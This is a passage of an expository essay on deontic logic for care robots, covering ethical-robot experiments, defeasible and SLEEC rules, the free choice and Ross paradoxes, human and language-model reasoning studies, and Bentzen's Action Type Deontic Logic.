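Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put a physical robot in a dilemma. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Only one robot, A, could detect the hole, and the others stood in for people.

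Robot A used a simulator and a simple rule instead of deontic logic. Every half second, the simulator, which ran on a laptop, predicted the results of about thirty possible moves, up to ten seconds ahead, for A and the robots around it. If the person was equally safe whatever A did, the rule selected a move that was safe for A. Otherwise, it selected the move that was least dangerous for the person.

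The researchers ran three sets of trials:

- **A alone.** It steered around the hole every time.
- **A and one stand-in heading for the hole.** A left its route, drove into the stand-in's path and triggered its collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run.
- **A and two stand-ins, equally far from the hole.** In 33 runs, A saved at least one in about 58 per cent and both in 9 per cent. In the remaining 42 per cent or so, it saved neither.

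In one of the failures, the predictions gave A no reason to choose one stand-in over the other, so it tried to save both and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes such a run as "really great dithering". The successes were largely accidental, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the simulator detected danger to one stand-in slightly earlier, and A went to that one.

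Choosing one at random would probably have worked better, since A never failed when it had only one stand-in to save. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two but left it out because they thought the choice should be made on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Thirty-three runs with toy-sized robots are weak evidence of how often a care robot would freeze, but they show that a robot can fail to help either person when its designers have not decided whom it should help first.

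Bringsjord's RAIR Lab called this outcome unacceptable and built a simulated counterpart, in which a robot has one health pack to give to two injured soldiers. Using the deontic cognitive event calculus, the robot detects the dilemma and looks for a way around it, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it chooses anyway. This prevents the dithering but doesn't settle which soldier should get the pack.

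### Rules that can lose

Many researchers now write a robot's duties as defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule opposes them. A theory in defeasible deontic logic consists of facts, rules, and a list of which rules override which. For Scheutz and Malle's robot, the rules might be "if she is in pain, give the drug" and "without permission, don't give it". When both apply, the robot derives only the duty from the rule that people ranked higher. In the usual versions of the logic, if nobody ranked them, it derives neither duty.

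Defeasible rules stop contradictions from spreading, but they also make conclusions provisional. A new fact or rule can cancel a conclusion, whereas in SDL a proof stays valid whatever premises one adds. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) traces this feature to norms themselves, since a new norm can override older ones. If the robot proves that it may lift Mrs Holm, that conclusion may no longer hold five minutes later, so the robot has to keep checking.

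Designers must also distinguish exceptions from violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines a norm as defeated when another norm creates an exception to it, and as violated when it applies and the facts don't satisfy it. Jones violates his duty to operate. If the robot treated his failure as an exception, it would conclude that the duty didn't apply and that Jones had done nothing wrong.

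Defeasible deontic logic therefore has a separate device for broken duties, a chain of the form "A, or failing that, B". Only A is obligatory until someone violates it, and then B becomes obligatory too. For Jones, the chain would be "operate, or failing that, don't tell her that you will". The rule "if he operates, he tells her" doesn't apply until he operates, so it produces no conflicting duty.

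*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tested this logic on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is forbidden, but a green sign permits entry, and the permission outranks the ban. A chain of duties covers violations by requiring the arm to keep the cube out of the centre or, failing that, to move it out. With the rules in force, the arm kept the cube entirely out of forbidden cells in 64.7 per cent of 400 runs, about six times as often as without the rules. A safety margin around the cube raised this to 88.7 per cent. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per verdict, whereas planning took 12.5 seconds per action.

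In another experiment, the researchers changed the rules during the run. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when its position became illegal, usually because the sign had just revoked the permission. In 114 of those runs, the arm had pushed the cube out by the next step. So a robot can act sensibly on a duty that arises from a violation, but it can also misperceive the scene and act on a duty that doesn't exist. In the main experiment, the duty to leave the centre arose 129 times, and in 68 of these the robot wrongly perceived the cube as being there.

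Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a numerical weight instead of ranking the norms, and the robot chooses the option whose violations have the smallest total weight. For their self-driving car, the duty to move right for the ambulance has weight 1 and the ban on moving into the cyclist has weight 2, so the car stays where it is if a cyclist is there. Broken duties need no special treatment, because breaking both a duty and its fallback always has a larger total weight than breaking the duty alone. But because weights are added, two more rules of weight 1 in favour of moving right would make the car move into the cyclist.

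People also change their instructions, which can create conflicts. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built a dialogue agent, SocialBot, that learns from users what it may tell others about them. SocialBot treats anything a user hasn't permitted as forbidden. If a ban covers everything that a permission covers, the later one applies. Otherwise, the ban applies wherever the two overlap, regardless of which came first. The researchers proved that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible. SocialBot also answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every type of conflict the researchers distinguish.

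The test involved only one kind of act, sharing a user's likes and dislikes, and the dialogues were synthetic. The rules also reflect choices that a user might not share. If Karli asks for her children to be told about her health, and a year later forbids sharing her medical records, the rules bar SocialBot from telling the children too, although she may have meant to keep that exception. And "you must tell my children" only permits SocialBot to tell them if the matter comes up. It never prompts SocialBot to tell them, so it does not help meet Bringsjord and colleagues' second condition, that robots perform their obligatory actions.

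### The curtain rule

If people can foresee the exceptions to a rule, they can write them into it and use ordinary logic. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed that philosophers, lawyers and specialists in a field write such rules together, and called them SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). In their main example, a nursing home resident asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it should keep them closed and tell her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

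Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into classical logic. They first have to interpret the word "unless". "A unless B" means only ¬B → A, not that exactly one of A and B is true. For example, somebody can say "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" and add, without contradiction, that Ana may join remotely from Rome. "A unless B, in which case C" adds a second part, B → C.

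Let *open*, *closed* and *explain* stand for the robot's obligations to open the curtains, to keep them closed and to tell her why. The translation works from the inside out.

1. "Keep them closed and explain, unless she is distressed, in which case open them" becomes (¬distressed → closed ∧ explain) ∧ (distressed → open).
2. "Open them, unless she is undressed, in which case line 1 applies" becomes (dressed → open) ∧ (¬dressed → line 1).
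3. All of this applies only if she asks. Adding that condition and collecting the others gives three conditionals:
   - asks ∧ dressed → open
   - asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → closed ∧ explain
   - asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

The rule's conditions exclude one another, so it never conflicts with itself. If a resident asks, is undressed and is calm, a standard prover can derive that the robot ought to keep the curtains closed and explain, but not that it ought to open them.

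The translation contains no deontic operator. "Open" and "closed" are just different letters, so neither schema 3 nor Chisholm's paradox can cause problems. But if another rule requires closed curtains while a roommate is asleep, the robot may derive both "open" and "closed" without any sign of an error. Engineers could add the premise that the two exclude each other, but then a clash would again make everything provable. It is better to find clashes before installing the rules, and Troquard and colleagues mention tools that other researchers have built for this.

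The rule also depends on what the robot has recorded. Troquard and colleagues give a version in the programming language Prolog, which makes the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. If the robot hasn't recorded that a resident is dressed, it therefore treats her as undressed, which protects her modesty. But if it hasn't recorded a resident's distress, it treats her as calm and will keep her curtains closed if she is undressed.

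### Who ranks the duties

Logic can show what follows from a priority and reveal that one is missing, but it cannot supply the priority. Somebody decided that distress matters more than modesty. If the nursing home had decided the opposite, that rule would be just as easy to translate, and the prover would correctly derive the opposite duty. The same is true of the ranking of Jones's worlds, the order of defeasible rules and the weight given to a cyclist.

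*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. It simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid with five victims and several hazard zones, which the vehicle ought not to enter. A user assigned the vehicle one victim, but it could pass others on the way, and each victim had a deadline. Five designs were run on the same 1,000 random scenarios. The results below are for the version in which hazards did not slow the vehicle.

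| Design | What it does | Runs in which it saved the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows the order and ignores hazards and other victims | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Diverts to others when that raises a total score | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Follows the order but avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Diverts to others but avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Does the same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

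The dutiful design saved 1.54 victims per run on average, against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic one, so keeping to the assignment did not reduce the number saved overall. It might in other scenarios, for example if the user assigns the victim who is hardest to reach. None of the five designs is more logical than the others, and the designers also chose the score, which awards 100 points for each rescue and deducts 100 for each death.

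The people to ask about a care robot's rules include clinicians, residents and their families. They could give Scheutz and Malle's robot a rule in the SLEEC form: "If she is in pain and asks for the drug, give it, unless you have no permission, in which case call the supervisor, unless you can't reach the supervisor and the drug is harmless, in which case give it and report this afterwards." A program can translate this rule into logic instantly, but a clinician has to judge whether any painkiller is harmless enough, and a lawyer has to judge whether the home may adopt the rule at all.

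The staff also have to decide whose wishes count when residents disagree, for example if Mr Lind wants the curtains open and his roommate wants them closed. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their method follows one person's norms at a time and cannot weigh those of several people.

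## How people use "must" and "may", and what standard logic makes of them

When the staff of a care home agree on a rule, somebody has to translate it into formulas, and a robot that explains itself has to translate formulas back into English. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is a poor guide to both translations when "or" follows "must" or "may", which is common.

### The letter you must post or burn

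The best-known example is Alf Ross's letter paradox, published in 1941. Let A be "you post the letter" and B be "you burn it". In SDL, necessitation and schema 2 together imply that whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. Since A → (A ∨ B) is a tautology, O(A) implies O(A ∨ B), so a duty to post the letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. B can be any sentence. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) gives a version in which the duty to pay tax implies a duty to pay tax or rob a bank.

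A modal logic is normal if it has necessitation and schema 2, so every normal logic of "ought" has Ross's paradox. *Action Type Deontic Logic* (Bentzen 2014) notes that Horty's logic is normal. The proof doesn't use schema 3, so allowing duties to conflict is not enough alone to avoid the paradox. Permission has the same problem. P(A) implies P(A ∨ B), because an ideal world in which you post the letter is also one in which you post it or burn it.

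Ross's paradox is not a contradiction, and SDL's defenders reply that O(A ∨ B) means only that you post or burn the letter in every ideal world. You still have a duty to post it, and you violate that duty if you burn the letter. On this view, "you must post it or burn it" is true but odd to say, because a speaker who knows that you must post it could say that instead, which would be more informative.

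Bentzen answers with a story about permission. An employer tells a woman that she may work through July, and doesn't mention until August that she could have taken a vacation instead. He says he wanted to be as precise as possible. By SDL's standards he was, since "you may work" implies "you may work or take a vacation" and not the other way round. But nobody would accept his excuse, because he hid one of her rights from her. Bentzen concludes that the employer has not understood the word "may".

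The story shows that an employee learns more from "you may work or take a vacation" than from "you may work". It doesn't settle whether the extra information is part of what the words mean or something she infers because her employer mentioned a vacation. Linguists still disagree about which explanation is right.

The rule behind Ross's paradox also causes trouble in sentences without "or". *Some Empirical Results Concerning Deontic Reasoning* (Yang and Bello, 2005) discusses Forrester's paradox, which is about killing gently. In a milder version, a care-home robot must not wake Mr Lind, but if it does wake him, it must wake him gently. Suppose it wakes him. Then it must wake him gently. Waking him gently implies waking him, so by the rule the robot must wake him, which contradicts the requirement not to.

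People seem to handle such cases by ranking the bad outcomes. When Yang and Bello gave the original version to 15 students, 53 per cent ranked the situations in the order the researchers had predicted, and the next most common order got 13 per cent. The sample is small, but the result fits the repair that ranks possible worlds, which also works for Jones and his operation.

### Sole or lobster

A waiter who tells you "You can have sole or lobster" has given you a choice. You conclude that you can have sole and that you can have lobster. In symbols, this free choice inference is

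P(A ∨ B) → (P(A) ∧ P(B)).

It is not valid in SDL. Suppose there is just one ideal world, in which you have sole and no lobster. Then P(A ∨ B) is true and P(B) is false. P(A ∨ B) is equivalent in SDL to P(A) ∨ P(B), which guarantees that at least one of the dishes is permitted but not that both are.

An engineer might be tempted to add free choice to SDL as an extra axiom. Bentzen shows in five steps why this would be a disaster:

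1. You must send the letter: O(A).
2. You must send the letter or burn it: O(A ∨ B), by Ross's paradox.
3. You may send the letter or burn it: P(A ∨ B), because whatever you must do, you may do.
4. You may send the letter and you may burn it: P(A) ∧ P(B), by free choice.
5. You may burn the letter: P(B).

Since B can be anything, a single duty now implies permission to do anything. A robot that acts on proofs of permission could start from its duty to knock on doors and prove that it may switch off a life-support machine. If its code also forbids switching off the machine, its theory is contradictory.

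Giving up "must implies may" would not help much. In SDL, P(A) already implies P(A ∨ B), and free choice then yields P(B), so a single permission would permit everything. Logicians usually reject free choice to avoid this. Bentzen thinks an ordinary English speaker would instead object to the step from line 1 to line 2, and he built a new logic, Action Type Deontic Logic, that blocks it.

### What people infer

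In 2014 Bentzen listed seventeen benchmarks for a deontic logic: nine inferences it should allow, six it should not, and two equivalences. SDL gets thirteen right. For example, in SDL "you may run and you may hide" correctly does not imply "you may run and hide". All four errors involve an "or" inside "must" or "may". SDL allows Ross's step for both duties and permissions, and in SDL you cannot infer "you may run and you may hide" from either "you may run or hide" or "you must run or hide".

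Bentzen based the benchmarks on his own linguistic intuitions and on discussions with people at his talks, and he said that he had not tested them statistically. In his 2017 chapter on social robots, he used an empirical study to show that people's deontic reasoning clashes with most formal deontic logics. He gave an example of how this clash can cause problems between people and robots, and concluded that deontic logics need to come closer to reasoning in natural language.

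Psychologists have since tested some of these inferences with larger groups. Johnson-Laird, Quelhas and Rasga (2021), in *The mental model theory of free choice permissions and paradoxical disjunctive inferences*, asked 173 psychology students in Lisbon whether conclusions followed from sentences about everyday actions. A typical question, translated from Portuguese, was whether "you are obligated to buy or to borrow" implies "you can buy". Half of the conclusions were about the first action and half about the second. The table gives the share of students who thought the conclusion followed.

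| Premise | "You can do A" (or B) | "You must do A" (or B) |
|---|---|---|
| You are permitted to do A or B | 98% | 4% |
| You are permitted to do A or you are permitted to do B | 94% | 6% |
| You are obligated to do A or B | 78% | 31% |
| You are obligated to do A or you are obligated to do B | 72% | 37% |

None of these conclusions follows in SDL. Most of the students also rejected the conclusions about "must", but most accepted the ones about "can", and nearly all did when the premise was a permission.

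The evidence against Ross's step is weaker. Two extra questions in the same experiment tested this step, which adds an "or", for example by going from "you are permitted to sing" to "you are permitted to sing or to dance". The students rejected it 60 per cent of the time, so a large minority of their answers agreed with SDL. In a second experiment, 139 students judged inferences about what is possible, for example that if a fire may have burnt down the yellow house, it "may have burnt down the yellow house or the green house, or both". They accepted only 29 per cent of the inferences that added an "or", compared with 91 per cent of those that removed one. This experiment tested possibilities rather than duties, so it is only indirect evidence about Ross's letter.

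People make free-choice inferences even without the word "or". In *An explanation of or-deletions and other paradoxical disjunctive inferences*, Rasga, Quelhas and Johnson-Laird (2022) told students that a professor had permitted them to do only one of two things: "You can do your homework" and "You can do the presentation slides." When asked whether they were permitted to do one of these, such as their homework, students answered yes 90 per cent of the time. When the professor instead required one of the two things, students still answered that each was permitted 87 per cent of the time. The researchers analysed the answers of 84 students, having excluded three others who failed simple check questions.

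These experiments asked people to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is an unusual task. *Negative Free Choice* (Marty, Romoli and colleagues, 2021) used pictures instead. Forty-five people in Britain learned what two children's parents allowed the children to buy at the supermarket. A green circle around a food meant that the child was allowed but not required to buy it, a red circle meant that the child was not allowed to, and a black square meant that the child had to. The participants then judged whether a sentence described a picture well.

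In pictures where Mia may buy one food but not the other, "It is permitted that Mia buys the pear or the burger" is true in SDL, yet participants rejected sentences of this kind 94 per cent of the time. They rejected them about as often when both foods were forbidden (96 per cent), but far less often when both were allowed (5 per cent).

People's judgements match SDL when the permission is negated. Participants rejected "It is not permitted that Mia buys the pear or the burger" for 90 per cent of the same pictures, because they took it to forbid both foods and one was allowed. This is the double prohibition inference, from "you may not do A or B" to "you may not do A and you may not do B". It is valid in SDL because if A ∨ B is false in every ideal world, so are A and B.

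These two results count against repairing SDL by simply defining "may A or B" as P(A) ∧ P(B). The negation of that formula means that at least one of the acts is not permitted, but people understand "may not A or B" to mean that neither is. A robot that translated "you may not give him aspirin or ibuprofen" this way could not prove that aspirin is forbidden.

Marty and colleagues were mainly interested in a rarer inference, which they call negative free choice. From "it is not required that Mia buys the popsicle and the avocado", some people infer that she doesn't have to buy either. This doesn't follow in SDL, since she might still have to buy one of them. Participants rejected such sentences 79 per cent of the time when one food was required. In a second experiment with 49 people, the researchers added "both" before the two foods, and the figure fell to 39 per cent. So if a nurse tells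 colleagues that they needn't both wash Mr Lind and turn him, some will conclude that they can skip the turning.

### Is it the words or the speaker?

Nearly everybody draws the free choice inference, which has two possible explanations. Either the choice is part of what "may" and "or" mean together, or listeners infer it from the speaker's decision to use those words.

The second explanation goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. If a man tells you his wife is in Oxford or Cambridge, you conclude that he doesn't know which, although his words don't mean that. You assume he is being helpful and would have named the city if he could. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama applied this idea to free choice. On their account, as Johnson-Laird and colleagues present it, the waiter's words mean P(A) ∨ P(B), as in SDL. He also implicates that you can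 have sole if and only if you can have lobster, P(A) ↔ P(B). By ordinary logic, the two formulas together imply P(A) ∧ P(B).

On this account, double prohibition needs no further explanation, because "You can't have sole or lobster" literally rules out both dishes and implicatures don't usually arise under "not". The account also explains why a speaker can take the choice back. In *An experimental investigation of implicature and homogeneity approaches to free choice*, Tieu, Bill and Romoli give the example of a speaker who says that Angie may buy the boat or the car and then adds, "I don't remember which one." If the first remark meant that she may buy either, the second should sound like a contradiction, but it doesn't.

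The rival account that Tieu and colleagues test is by the philosopher Simon Goldstein. On this account, "Angie is allowed to buy the boat or the car" literally means P(A) ∧ P(B). The sentence also presupposes that either both purchases are allowed or neither is, which linguists call a homogeneity presupposition. Presuppositions survive negation, so "John hasn't stopped smoking" still presupposes that he used to smoke. Likewise, the negative sentence about Angie asserts that the two purchases are not both allowed and keeps the presupposition, so it follows that neither is allowed. To explain "I don't remember which one", Goldstein has to add an unspoken operator that removes the free-choice meaning. This is a disadvantage, since the implicature account needs no new meanings for "may" or "or".

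The two accounts differ on the case where Angie may buy the boat but not the car. If free choice is an implicature, the positive sentence is true but misleading, and the negative one is false. If free choice comes from homogeneity, neither sentence is true or false, because each has a false presupposition.

Tieu and colleagues tested this with a puppet that made guesses. Participants gave it a large strawberry if it was totally right, a small one if it was totally wrong, and a medium one for anything in between. In the first experiment, 60 people judged sentences about what a character named Angie was allowed to buy, and most gave the medium strawberry to both the positive and the negative sentences. Another 60 judged plain sentences such as "Angie will buy the boat or the car" after she had bought both. They treated the positive and negative versions differently, so free choice did not behave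 like the "not both" reading of these plain sentences, which is widely thought to be an implicature.

However, participants also gave a medium strawberry 86 per cent of the time for "Nina is allowed to buy the peach and the carrot" when she was allowed only the peach. That sentence is false, so people may have been rewarding the puppet for being half right. Later experiments trained participants not to do this, or replaced "or" with "any" and showed nine objects instead of three. The difference between free choice and ordinary implicatures appeared in all four experiments.

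Other evidence also suggests that free choice is not an implicature. Marty and colleagues found that about a third of the time, people took "it is permitted that Mia buys bananas" to suggest that she doesn't have to, whereas they drew free choice more than 90 per cent of the time. This difference is hard to explain if one mechanism produces both inferences. In an experiment by Emmanuel Chemla and Lewis Bott, which Johnson-Laird and colleagues describe, engineers evacuating the Earth were allowed to save artefacts but not living creatures. Most participants quickly judged it false that an engineer "is allowed to save a hammer or a lion". Under time pressure, people drew other inferences classed as implicatures less often, but drew free choice just as often. Those who think free choice is an implicature can reply that it takes little effort to compute, because the sentence itself already names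 the alternatives.

Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose a third account, in which "or" itself lists possibilities and each one holds unless the listener knows otherwise. If the waiter adds that the lobster has run out, you rule out the lobster but keep the sole as a possibility. They argue that the professor's list of two permissions is a problem for the implicature theories, which apply to single sentences, not to three in a row. A leading version of those theories also doesn't predict free choice from "you're permitted to speak or you're permitted to sing", an inference that 94 per cent of the Lisbon students accepted.

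Free choice looks like more than an ordinary implicature, but the matter isn't settled. Tieu and colleagues discuss how an implicature theory could be amended to fit their results. Nobody has yet found an account of the meaning that covers permission, prohibition and forgetful speakers without extra devices.

How a builder should fix the robot depends on which side of the dispute is right. If free choice is part of the meaning, then P(A ∨ B) is a mistranslation of "you may do A or B", and the robot needs a different formula or a different logic. If free choice is an implicature, the theorem prover can keep using SDL, but the robot also needs a component that works out what people convey beyond their words. It needs the same component to predict, before it speaks, what people will conclude from what it says.

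### Paracetamol or ibuprofen

Suppose Mr Lind has a headache at night. The nurse tells the robot, "He may have paracetamol or ibuprofen," and then leaves for another ward.

If the robot stores this as P(paracetamol ∨ ibuprofen) and reasons in SDL, it can prove neither that Mr Lind may have paracetamol nor that he may have ibuprofen. A robot that acts only on proofs gives him neither drug and tries to call the nurse back, leaving him in pain even though she thought she had approved both. The delay is frustrating, but the robot is unlikely to poison him. A robot that only checks whether its plan fits the permitted description "gives paracetamol or ibuprofen" would be worse, because it would accept either drug even if the nurse was unsure which one the doctor had allowed.

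If the robot applies free choice, it stores two permissions and can give him either drug immediately. Most people would do the same, and it is right if the nurse meant to offer a choice. But suppose she had added, "The doctor allowed one of them, I don't remember which." Mr Lind has kidney disease, and the doctor allowed only paracetamol. A robot that always applies free choice to the first sentence could prove that it may give him ibuprofen, which might damage his kidneys further. Here the SDL formula is the correct translation, and the robot should ask which drug the doctor allowed.

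So neither reading is safe for every use of the sentence. The philosopher Hans Kamp, whose work in the 1970s revived interest in free choice, suggested telling them apart by whether the speaker is granting a permission or only reporting one. A doctor who prescribes "paracetamol or ibuprofen" creates both permissions, while a nurse who passes on a half-remembered note does not. The robot could use this clue, but it isn't reliable, because the sentences in the supermarket experiment only described the parents' rules and people still took them to offer a choice.

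The sentence also leaves open whether Mr Lind may have both drugs at once. In Bentzen's benchmarks, permission for each of two things does not imply permission for both together. According to the mental-model theory, listeners take "permitted to speak or to sing" to allow doing both until they learn otherwise. Many pairs of drugs are unsafe to combine, so a robot should not treat the combination as permitted by default.

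The greater danger arises when the robot answers questions. Suppose its theory is now complete and correct, and includes the rules that Mr Lind may have paracetamol and must not have ibuprofen. A temporary nurse who doesn't know him asks, "May he have paracetamol or ibuprofen?" The robot's prover derives P(paracetamol ∨ ibuprofen) from P(paracetamol) in SDL, so the robot answers "Yes". The nurse takes this to mean that either drug is allowed, and gives him ibuprofen because she is already holding the box.

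Every premise in the robot's theory was true and every step of its proof was valid. What the robot told the nurse was true but misleading if free choice is an implicature, and false if free choice is part of the meaning, but the effect on Mr Lind's kidneys is the same in both cases.

Engineers can prevent this accident before linguists settle how free choice works. The robot should say separately that he may have paracetamol and that he may not have ibuprofen. When it hears "may A or B", it should store two permissions unless there is a sign that the speaker is unsure. When it hears "may not A or B", it should store two prohibitions. Free choice is then a rule for translating sentences and not an axiom, so the robot cannot carry out the five-step derivation. It can still derive P(A ∨ B) from P(A), but it cannot then derive P(B).

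### Language models as interpreters

The translation is hard to program by hand because signs of uncertainty in speech are hard to list in advance, so a language model is an obvious candidate for the job. In *大規模言語モデルの規範的推論能力の評価* ("Evaluating the normative reasoning ability of large language models"), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested how eight models handle "must" and "may". The paper is in Japanese, but the 1,120 test inferences are in English. Of these, 640 are about duties and permissions, and the rest are about what is certain or possible. Each model had to answer whether one sentence follows from another. Where SDL and common sense differ, the researchers counted the common-sense answer as correct.

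All eight models handled free choice much as people do. They accepted inferences such as "You may travel to Japan or France, so you may travel to Japan" between 83 and 100 per cent of the time. They varied widely on Ross's paradox. GPT-4 Turbo rejected inferences such as "You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie" 5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 40 per cent, and the small model Phi-3-mini 82.5 per cent. Four of the eight models accepted Ross's inference more often than not, so they followed common sense on free choice and SDL on Ross's paradox.

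Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, accepted free choice every time, Ross's step in about 90 per cent of cases, and "must implies may" in about 82 per cent. Together, these three inferences turn any duty into permission for everything. The test posed each step separately, so it doesn't show whether the model would combine them and conclude that it may burn the letter. The other models scored lower on "must implies may", perhaps partly because of the wording. One item asks whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", and a person could reasonably answer no, since a duty leaves no choice.

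Some of the models did better when the prompt included one solved example of each inference pattern. One of these examples was Ross's letter, with the answer that the step does not follow. GPT-4o's overall score on duties and permissions rose from 84 to 97 per cent, but the score of Phi-3-mini, which had done best without examples, fell from 86 to 74 per cent.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. A later benchmark, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), also includes free choice and Ross's paradox, and adds eight patterns that combine several premises, such as a general rule and a particular case. These patterns are closer to what a care robot needs, because it has to apply the home's rules to Mr Lind, not just rephrase them.

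## Deontic logics built to match ordinary language

Bentzen designed Action Type Deontic Logic to block Ross's paradox and allow the free choice inference, and it meets all seventeen of his benchmarks. An earlier version appears in his dissertation, *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2010).

### Types, tokens and a special "or"

An action type is a kind of act, such as sending a letter. An action token is one particular act, such as the robot sending Mrs Holm's letter at nine on Tuesday. A token can belong to many types at once, since the same trip to the postbox may count as sending a letter, running an errand and taking a walk.

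Standard deontic logic (SDL) applies "ought" to whole sentences. Bentzen applies "must" and "may" to action types, as von Wright did in 1951, and adds action tokens (particular acts), which von Wright left out. We rarely talk about particular acts before they happen, but on this view "you may eat an apple" is indirectly about them. It means that at least one of the acceptable acts open to you is an act of eating an apple.

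A model starts with a set G, which contains the acceptable tokens available to one agent in one situation. G must have at least one member. Each basic type covers some, all or none of the tokens in G, and the rest follows from these definitions:

- "Not T" covers the tokens in G that T does not cover.
- "T and S" covers the tokens that are of both types.
- "T or S" covers the tokens that are of at least one of the types, provided that T and S each cover some token. Otherwise it covers nothing.
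- may[T] is true when at least one token in G is of type T.
- must[T] is true when every token in G is of type T.

The unusual part is the proviso on "or", which Bentzen describes as a criterion of relevance or availability. It applies only inside "must" and "may". "Or" keeps its ordinary logical meaning between whole sentences, so a robot can still infer "he has fallen or wandered off" from "he has fallen".

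### Two ways to send a letter

Suppose Mrs Holm has given the robot a letter, and the only acceptable acts are dropping it into the postbox (token *a*) and handing it in at the post office (token *b*).

| Action type | Acceptable tokens |
|---|---|
| send | *a*, *b* |
| use the postbox | *a* |
| use the post office | *b* |
| burn | none |

Every token is a sending, so must[send] is true. No acceptable act is a burning, so "send or burn" covers nothing, which makes both must[send or burn] and may[send or burn] false. Ross's step from "send" to "send or burn" therefore fails for both duties and permissions.

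"Use the postbox or use the post office" covers both tokens, so the robot must do one or the other. It may do either, but doesn't have to do either one in particular. It is not permitted to do both, since no token is of both types.

Free choice holds in every model. If some acceptable token is of type "T or S", then "T or S" covers something. By the proviso, T and S then each cover something, so both are permitted. The five-step derivation that makes free choice disastrous as an extra axiom in SDL fails here at its second line, Ross's step.

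The proviso also prevents a less obvious problem. In classical logic, "gives the medicine" is equivalent to "gives it after checking the name, or gives it without checking the name". If a logic treats the two as interchangeable and also has free choice, then permission to give the medicine includes permission to skip the check. In Bentzen's logic they aren't interchangeable, because if every acceptable giving includes a check, the shorter phrase covers something but the longer one covers nothing. As a result, a theorem prover can't simplify what stands inside "may" by the usual rules.

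### Why the logic is decidable

Bentzen proves that if a formula containing n basic action types is true in some model, it is true in a model with at most 2^n tokens. Each token can be described by a string of n ones and zeros showing which of the types it belongs to, and there are 2^n possible strings. Extra tokens with the same string don't affect whether the formula is true, so all but one can be discarded. A program can therefore determine whether the formula is true in some model by checking only the small models.

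Checking them one by one soon becomes impractical, since three types give 8 strings and 255 non-empty sets of tokens, but five types give more than four billion sets. However, a smaller model is always enough. To build it, we first rewrite every must[T] in the formula as the equivalent "not may[not T]". Then, for each action term, including the parts of longer terms, we keep one token of that type if there is one, and we keep at least one token in all. Each term still covers something exactly when it did before, so the formula keeps its truth value. The number of tokens then grows only with the length of the formula, which makes the problem NP-complete, like the lightweight deontic logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni.

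### Hitting and pushing

The seventeen benchmarks do not include double prohibition, by which "you may not do A or B" forbids both acts. The logic gets this inference wrong, as its definitions show. Suppose that hitting is never acceptable but pushing sometimes is, such as pushing Mr Lind's wheelchair.

1. "Hit" covers nothing.
2. By the proviso, "hit or push" covers nothing.
3. So may[hit or push] is false, and "you may not hit or push" is true.
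4. But "you may push" is also true.

Moving the "not" inside doesn't help. "Not (hit or push)" covers every token in G, so must[not (hit or push)] is true as well.

SDL handles double prohibition correctly. Del Pinal, Bassi and Sauerland (2024), in *Free choice and presuppositional exhaustification*, also consider the standard semantics appropriate for it.

The error could matter in a care home. Suppose the home's code permits paracetamol for headaches, and a nurse tells the robot, "You may not give Mr Lind paracetamol or ibuprofen tonight." If the robot's theory applies both sentences to Mr Lind, they contradict each other in SDL, and a consistency check would reveal the conflict. In Action Type Deontic Logic they are consistent, and together they forbid only ibuprofen. The robot could prove that it may give him paracetamol, against the nurse's instruction. Engineers can avoid this by storing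 the instruction as two prohibitions, one for each drug.

The robot's answers can mislead people too. When the temporary nurse asks whether Mr Lind may have "paracetamol or ibuprofen" and only paracetamol is allowed, the logic yields "no". She may conclude that he can have neither and leave his headache untreated, but that is still safer than the "yes" SDL gives.

### Why free choice and double prohibition clash

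Goldstein (2019), in *Free choice and homogeneity*, explains why a logic like this one had to lose double prohibition. The proof uses two properties of logical consequence. Transitivity lets one chain inferences, and contraposition means that if B follows from A, then not-A follows from not-B.

1. By free choice, "you may do A or B" implies "you may do B".
2. By contraposition, "you may not do B" implies "you may not do A or B".
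3. By double prohibition, "you may not do A or B" implies "you may not do A".
4. By transitivity, "you may not do B" implies "you may not do A".
5. By contraposition, "you may do A" implies "you may do B".

Since A and B can be any acts, one permission would then permit everything. Bentzen defines consequence in the ordinary way, as truth in every model where the premises are true, and his negation of sentences is classical, so his logic has transitivity and contraposition. It therefore can't include both free choice and double prohibition without letting one permission permit everything.

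Goldstein credits Luis Alonso-Ovalle with using double prohibition in 2006 to argue that free choice is an implicature. In alternative semantics, "or" introduces a set of options and "may" applies to each. Goldstein shows that this theory fails in the same kind of case, where one act is allowed and the other is not. *Expressing permission* describes the same difficulty for theories that make free choice an entailment.

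### More trouble with "or"

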